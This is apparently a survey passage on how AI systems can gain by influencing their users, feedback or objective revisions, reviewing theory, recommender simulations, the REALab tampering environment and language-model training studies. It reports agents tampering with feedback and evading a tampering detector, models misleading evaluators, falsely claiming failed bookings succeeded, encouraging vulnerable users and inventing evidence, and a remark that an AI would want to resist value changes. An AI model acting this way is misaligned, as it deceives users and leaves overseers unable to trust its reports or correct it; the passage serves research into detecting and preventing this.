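| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable, but open to influence |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If they answer independently, there is a one in four chance that the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child's objective then depends on whom the child asks, not on a fact settled beforehand. The child cannot gain from this on average, because both parents are equally likely to say banker. But if the child knows both answers in advance, it can choose its objective by choosing which parent to ask. A report writer could do the same if it knew which of two managers cares only about minutes watched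 and could decide which one receives the report.

An agent can gain by rigging even when the rigging is wasteful under every objective it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both objectives. A child who knows what each parent will answer still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better for a future banker and for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

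An agent can also gain by not asking what its objective should be. In a grid world designed by Armstrong and colleagues, money lies to the north, a stethoscope lies to the south, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives its two possible objectives equal weight. In one run, both parents would choose the doctor objective. An agent that asks can score at most 0.7, while one that goes straight for the money scores 4.9 under the equal weighting. The agent therefore learns not to ask, and scores −0.1 by the doctor objective that either parent would have given it. A recommender whose team would certainly object to regretted minutes would gain in the same way from a report that never raises the question.

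An agent can gain by influencing its objective even when the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent cannot make its preferred objective more likely. In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the objectives "white wins" and "black wins" each have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses. Checking only how often each objective was adopted would not reveal the problem.

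The counterfactual design makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an agent told to maximize a reward written in an envelope. The agent cannot change its objective if the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, but it can write the message itself if the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now. Under the counterfactual design, the instruction refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, so the agent gains nothing by writing a message.

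Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that developers revise objectives because they could not settle everything in advance. The more freedom people keep to change the rule itself, the harder it is to make the result independent of what the system does.

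### When people's preferences also change

Direct learning assumes a fixed intended objective, but the people doing the revising may change what they want, partly because of the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the world and that state, so the same person may score the same event differently before and after their state changes.

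In the main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. He values this at −100 at first, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values further content at +100. If the system keeps showing him the content and adds up his evaluations as he makes them, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The best policy under this objective is therefore to convert him. This policy is bad according to Bob's original preferences but good according to his new ones, so the model alone does not determine which policy is best.

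Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a person if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy has this effect. The baseline of inaction can be hard to define, particularly for a report writer, because a Monday without a report would also affect the team's decision.

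They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find problems with each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob is optimal |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulation can pay off in one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Entrenches early preferences and may still change the person |
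| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and still permits some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's for the next step only | Still permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
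| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences is not always safe. The system gains nothing from changing the standard by which it is judged, but it can still change the person's preferences as a side effect of satisfying the original ones. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would dislike the life. A system that optimizes for his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he now rates each step at −10.

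Under the last objective in the table, the system may follow a policy only if that policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it chooses one for which no alternative is better by some of these preferences without being worse by others. This rules out converting Bob, but also every other action in that example. Each of the other seven objectives can produce a policy that some version of the person would consider worse than having no system.

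Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A shorter horizon removes influence that takes several steps to carry out or to raise reward, but it leaves clickbait, which earns reward immediately. A system that looks further ahead can learn that clickbait loses viewers' trust, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if changing a person's preferences permanently raises the average reward, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

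All eight objectives concern a user whose tastes the system might change (user tampering), but the problem also applies to overseers. Suppose a year of reports about viewing figures leads the team to care less about regret. The team then revises the objective in the direction the reports encouraged, sincerely and with accurate information. Revising the objective frequently would not correct this. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a reward model, because someone whose preferences have already changed may simply confirm the new ones.

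### Reward need not become the system's goal

None of these results shows that a trained system will try to influence its revision. The agents in the models know the relevant causal relationships and choose the best policy available. A path in a diagram means only that a decision could raise a later reward. Clark, whose argument covers a very wide range of goals, concedes that an argument is not a prediction if it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size.

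Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the more basic objection that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the system pursues. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot need not represent the button. If it later learns what the button does, it will have been reinforced for handling trash but never for pressing buttons.

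Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success as such. Training also favours anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

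*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, citing a result that tampering combined with self-preservation, where feasible, is the optimal strategy for maximizing reward. This is compatible with Turner's position, because the result describes the best strategy for a system that maximizes reward, while Turner questions whether training produces such a system. His argument covers a family of training methods called policy-gradient methods, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. That gap matters because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards, tests and AI training before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

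The objection gives a reason to doubt that the trash robot would rewrite its reward function to receive a higher number, but it is less effective against some other forms of tampering. A robot that had come to pursue clean floors might still resist an update that would make it pursue something else. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. This kind of resistance matters more for objective revision, and it doesn't require the system to care about reward.

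### Selection can favour influence without a plan

Training can also produce behaviour that influences a system's revision even if the system never represents that revision. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three conditions that are often conflated under the word "incentive". An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

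One test of this uses a prediction problem in which two targets vary randomly around zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other less variable in the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the predictor to reduce its present error, learns the intended answer of zero for both, so the predictor's behavior doesn't reveal the incentive to make later targets easier to predict.

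Krueger and colleagues then add population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of performance stays the same, but learners that happen to make the next round easier score better when compared, so the method copies them. In many runs, the learners come to sacrifice current accuracy for an easier problem later, though no individual learner has to plan this. In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

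Developers make similar comparisons by hand. Suppose the video site tries several report writers each quarter and keeps whichever one coincided with the largest rise in minutes watched. If one writer happens to play down complaints, the site leaves the old objective in place, minutes continue to rise, and the site keeps that writer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the general principle that patterns of computation gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads to their selection. It includes developers' decisions about what to retrain and deploy in that selection, alongside the reward.

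This argument applies to a particular system only if some version of it produces the influential behaviour, since selection cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. According to the behavioral selection essay, many current models probably never learn certain reward-raising tricks because they don't try them during training. The benefit must also reach the version that caused it. For example, a comparison of report writers after one week would miss a gain that takes a month to appear.

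Krueger and colleagues tried to break that link by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in their small tests but not in the simulated recommender. Developers can also select against misleading reports by testing for them and rejecting the writers that produce them. This selection favours honest writers, along with any that mislead only in ways the tests miss.

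Different motives can also produce the same selected behaviour. A writer may play down complaints because readers like cheerful reports, because it has learned to do whatever scores well, or because it wants to keep the objective unchanged. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in use, depending on the motive. It adds that the behavioral selection model omits how a system's own reflection might change its motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) considers reward-seeking a plausible result of training because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning. It finds several similar goals, also centred on doing well in training and evaluation, plausible for the same reason. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes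 the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to the pursuit of these goals.

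## Simulations: agents that learn to change their users or their feedback

Theory can identify when a system would gain by influencing people or feedback, but not whether the system would learn to do so in training. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested this with simple learning agents in simulated worlds. The agents often learned the strategy when it was available and increased their reward, although nobody had told them to look for it. But the researchers had written the rules for how the simulated people responded, and some later work tries to make those people more realistic.

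### A recommender that learned to polarize its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulated recommender that offers political articles to one user at a time. An episode consists of 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns 1 point per click. It trained on five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

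| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Partisan users react against articles from the other side. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist does not react. No click probability can exceed 0.75.

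Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles gets an average of 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, those get an average of only 0.7 clicks, but the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles rises from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get an average of about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

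The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has offered from each source and how many the user has clicked. It has no access to the click probabilities or the polarization rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with basic Q-learning, which provably converges towards the best strategy. The deep-learning version common in industry might have settled on a harmless strategy even if tampering scored higher.

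They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of an episode, and their clicks revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely click, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, articles close to what that user already liked. The recommender learned the same strategy each time they retrained it, and also used it on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

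Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stays with the most successful one. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a recommender can do well without tampering. But about three of the ten random articles come from the side the user opposes, so it also polarizes partisans, though by accident. With a factor of 1.1, three such articles raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.53. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a recommender would earn if it left opinions alone.

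### Why this differs from reward tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if a recommender can raise its reward by changing a user's interests. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, under the same training, if recommendations could not change later preferences. This definition doesn't depend on intent. The centrist user allows a rough version of the comparison, because no recommendation will change that user's preferences.

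In one illustration, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends appear in the photos. The recommender has identical records of the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A user's next click therefore depends partly on interests that the recommender cannot observe but that its recommendations may change. A causal influence diagram represents this as a path from a recommendation, through the user's later interests, to later reward.

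In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent tampered with its reward by changing how many points a diamond earned. The news recommender always earns 1 point per click, but it changes how often the user clicks, so the user is part of the environment and not the reward function. The same is true of a viewer of the video site. The head of the team, however, is part of the process that sets the reward, because they read the report and approve a new reward function.

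This difference rules out most remedies for reward tampering. The revision-aware, direct-learning and counterfactual designs all assume that the hidden quantity the agent is learning about does not affect what happens next. But a user's interests affect what they click, and a recommender that ignored those clicks would have nothing to learn from.

The revision-blind design could also apply to recommenders. Developers would model a user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, so it would gain nothing by changing the real user. But if the user later took up politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would keep serving the old interests. To update the model safely, developers would need to distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

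Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to make that separation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, users become more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their tastes move to certain regions of the preference space. The researchers estimated how users' preferences would develop under random recommendations, and penalized a recommender for content that users would not have valued with those preferences or with their initial ones.

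| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove users' tastes towards a single region, and the short-sighted one did so less. The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points but reduced engagement by about 30%, so a company that judges its recommenders by engagement would have a reason to drop it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they caution that it will not do so in all real settings.

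### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision-warning system makes collisions rarer. A recommender can cause one by changing who uses the service or what those people like.

In the prediction test, selection among learners revealed an incentive that ordinary training had left hidden. The same happened in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect. Agents trained with a simple method did so, but agents that also went through selection in large populations often cooperated.

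Q-learning sometimes failed this test without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though Krueger and colleagues had set the weight on future rewards to zero. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore credits its current move with a benefit that came from the previous one, which makes cooperating look at least as good as defecting.

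A report writer trained only on the current week's score could make the same error. Suppose cheerful reports help to keep an easy objective in place, and the writer tends to keep one style for weeks. Cheerful reports will then coincide with high scores, so training may reinforce the cheerful style. Training on short-term scores therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will learn only behaviour that raises its score immediately.

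In the simulated news service, users always become more interested in the topic that the recommender puts first, and users who like what they see visit more often. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user. Krueger and colleagues stress that some shift is built into the simulation. Selection added to it only in recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy it produced less shift than ordinary training. A test on a weak recommender could therefore miss an incentive that would affect a stronger one.

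*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* reran this simulation with a selection score that gave no credit for changing users' preferences. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. Moving learners between copies of the environment, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

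More recent work studies these shifts as part of performative prediction, the field concerned with predictions that alter what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of change: changes in the population and changes in how its members respond. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and they analyse when repeated retraining can keep up with both sources of change. A platform therefore cannot assume that its recommender caused a change in its users' tastes.

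### REALab: feedback that an agent can move

The simulated news readers could not change the recommender's objective. REALab, a test environment from DeepMind, comes closer to objective revision because the agent can interfere with the signals that specify its task. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that ordinary simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot touch. REALab instead stores each signal as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving either block falsifies the current reading, and moving one of them also falsifies every later reading. The blocks represent anything that conveys feedback, including a human supervisor.

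In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The researchers record the true score separately, so they can tell when the agent's reading is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents. One learned from rewards and went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. Another learned by imitating demonstrations and did not tamper. The third received advice on the value of each possible action and always chose the one with the highest immediate reading. It gathered apples as intended until it came close to a block, which it then picked up.

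*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) gives figures for these and other agents. It counts an episode as tampering if the reading is ever wrong by more than 10. In the table, "approval" means the same kind of advice about actions, and cells with two numbers show results for two learning methods.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
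| Rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards through the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |

The first agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The most worrying case is the agent trained with a penalty. The researchers had trained a detector that missed no tampering by a new agent. When they used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. Penalizing the misleading reports that developers detect could similarly teach a report writer to mislead in ways they don't detect.

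With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently. Moving a block may inflate the feedback, but training doesn't credit the move for this. The proof assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every action by the same amount, which the paper describes as too strong an assumption for many real settings. For example, an AI writer might persuade its readers that cheerful reports are best, which would raise their ratings of cheerful reports in particular. The approval in these experiments also came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more accurate than most human feedback.

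Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when an agent's work brings it into contact with its feedback. A robot that moves objects may seldom affect its supervisor's judgement, but an agent that has to talk to its supervisor affects it constantly. A system that writes reports for the people who revise its objective is always in contact with its feedback, like a REALab agent that is always next to a block.

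### How real users differ from simulated ones

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulation's polarization rule on research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulated users also stay for all 30 recommendations. A real reader who saw seven unwelcome articles in a row might close the app, which would make the strategy less effective.

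*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models readers who push back. For example, a platform keeps showing someone articles in favour of an issue they oppose. If they gradually use the platform less, their opinion returns to where it started. They can also cut back just enough to limit how far their opinion shifts while still enjoying the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to recommenders that draw on social networks, where users deliberately ignore some recommendations. Both models are theoretical, and their users know what they originally thought. These users can also ignore recommendations more freely than a team can ignore the one weekly report it depends on.

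Newer simulations replace hand-coded users with learned models of users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models that have personas and memories, and describes simulation as the main way to study long-term effects when live experiments aren't feasible. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a model that predicts engagement from a user's history, but cautions that this model is "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". When its researchers changed five-star ratings in a history to one star, the predicted interest in similar items fell sharply. This shows that the model responds to a changed history, but not that it can predict how months of recommendations would change a person.

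A simulation can have more realistic users without having a better objective. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) aims to improve long-term satisfaction, but it still uses simulated clicks as the recommender's reward, in sessions of at most 20 steps.

### Field evidence

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a real feed algorithm can change opinions. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned US users of the social network X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.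 It had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on hostility between the parties.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promotes conservative content and leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they leave the algorithmic feed. This may help explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no political effect when it replaced the algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. A platform that tests for influence only by switching its recommender off could miss lasting effects that the recommender has already had.

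The experiment compares a feed algorithm with no algorithm, so it doesn't show user tampering. Engagement and opinions both changed, but the algorithm may not have learned to raise engagement by changing opinions. On average, opinions also moved towards the content the algorithm promoted, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans move away from opposing content. To detect user tampering on a real platform, researchers would need to follow and compare the users of two recommenders that differ only in whether training rewards them for engagement gained by changing users' preferences.

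## Training experiments: language models rewarded by approval or by a score they can edit

The simulated recommenders could influence people only by choosing what to show them. A language model writes to the people who score it, so it can also flatter them, mislead them or leave things out. Researchers have trained language models on people's approval, on the reactions of simulated users and on scores that the models can set themselves. Most of these models learned to raise the score in ways nobody wanted. The training ranged from setups that resembled ordinary practice to setups that looked nothing like it, and the most cited result is in dispute over how realistic its training was.

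### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Their two models were small and are now several generations old. Llama 2 7B answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. It was rewarded by either a general reward model, trained on the preferences of visitors to a public site that compares chatbots, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

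People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
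| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The model trained to answer questions invented or selected evidence more convincingly, and the one trained to program wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests even though it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often.

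*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious bugs in this setup. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to about 480 before giving them to the model. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened passages, judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

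Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, which used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both models and had the answering model reason before it chose. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and so did the reward. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompt but removed the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing passage therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the switch of model or prompt may explain why the pattern disappeared. They did not run the test that would separate the two.

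They also did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming training. It remains true that people approved many more wrong outputs after this training, but the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary, competently built training has this effect.

Wen's team has defended the missing text as realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long source either. The original paper never mentions this, and a developer who found the same fault in a training system would fix it. Still, the setup is fairly close to how people revise objectives. The head of the video site's team reads two pages and never opens the viewing logs. The Monday report also differs from Wen's experiment in that its writer has the logs and could be accurate. Neither the original experiment nor the corrected one paired a well-informed writer with a judge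 who could not see the source.

### Paid annotators and end users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far ordinary training on paid annotators' feedback leads a model to act on it. They note that models in real products have learned to mislead people, but from end users' feedback rather than annotators', as in OpenAI's 2025 flattery incident.

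A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and the model can adapt to what they reveal. Someone who reads and rates the same writer's report every week is much more like a user than an annotator.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on real users of Meta's chatbot. They built a reward model that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a reply, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

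| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase takes hearts from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished.

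This is a mild exploit, and Han and colleagues found nothing like the deception in Wen's study. But they looked for changes by reading samples and measuring how positive the tone was, which they acknowledge misses finer changes. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They propose using the reward model's predictions, along with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to decide which new versions to release. Pleasing users would then help a version both during training and when the company decides whether to release it.

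### Manipulation aimed at two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They trained Llama 3 8B on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Like those in Wen's study, the models are now old.

One of their settings tested a case that the dispute over Wen's study left untested, in which the writer is well informed and the judge is not. An assistant tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested that they might not want to travel after all.

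In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Williams and colleagues designed 2% of these users to be vulnerable, meaning that they rated the chatbot well when it encouraged them. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot received background on each user that hinted at whether that person was easily led. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give everyone else proper advice. It learned the same distinction even when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

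An audit based on averages will probably miss this. Even if the chatbot harms every vulnerable user, 98% of its conversations are fine. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and may take a single bad one for an isolated mistake. Standard tests are even less likely to catch the behaviour, because their prompts lack the cues that trigger it. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Auditors have a better chance if they draw on the training conversations and compare different kinds of user, but outsiders rarely have access to those conversations.

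The same arithmetic applies if one model writes reports for 50 teams and misleads only the team whose head gives high ratings to good news. A check across all 50 teams could find 98% of its reports accurate, higher than the 96% that Anthropic's staff found for their summaries of ordinary traffic.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, which improved the chatbot's test scores but hardly changed how it treated users. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The REALab agents similarly responded to a penalty by tampering in smaller steps.

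The chatbot's written reasoning would not have helped an overseer much either. It almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, even though Williams and colleagues had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning. They caution that such text may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

### Training for persuasion

Han's and Williams's models learned to earn approval, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for winning over an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose one message from each pair. Training reinforced the messages that most of the audience preferred. GPT-4o then checked new messages for five kinds of problem. These became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though El and Zou had told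 the models to stay truthful.

Populist rhetoric appeared in about a quarter of the campaign statements even before training, but the other four problems stayed below 8% throughout. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's posts, where disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while in Llama's posts it fell. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and people preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The gain in appeal therefore also held for real readers, though the comparison doesn't show whether the false claims caused it.

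Wei, Desai and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026). They trained two small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. After each turn the juror states a probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward is the total rise in that probability. Because the list is fixed, it is fairly easy to identify claims with no basis in the evidence.

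Facing a stubborn juror, who starts at a probability of 10%, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also became more persuasive, raising the juror's probability by an average of 86 points, up from 49 for the smaller model and 37 for the larger. By the end of training, nearly every case argued to the stubborn juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73% of cases argued to a neutral one. The trained models also invented more claims in tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

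A company that trained a report-writing model on how often readers accept its recommendations would be using much the same reward. If the result carries over, the model might invent more support for its recommendations when a reader is more sceptical but cannot check the sources.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors knew their claims were false. They showed the models invented claims from different stages of training and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims from later stages were easier to recognize as false, yet the later models were worse at recognizing them, particularly when asked in the middle of their own argument. Some of the fabrication therefore seems to result from the models becoming less able to tell evidence from invention. Asking such a model whether its report is accurate would be a poor check, even if it answered sincerely.

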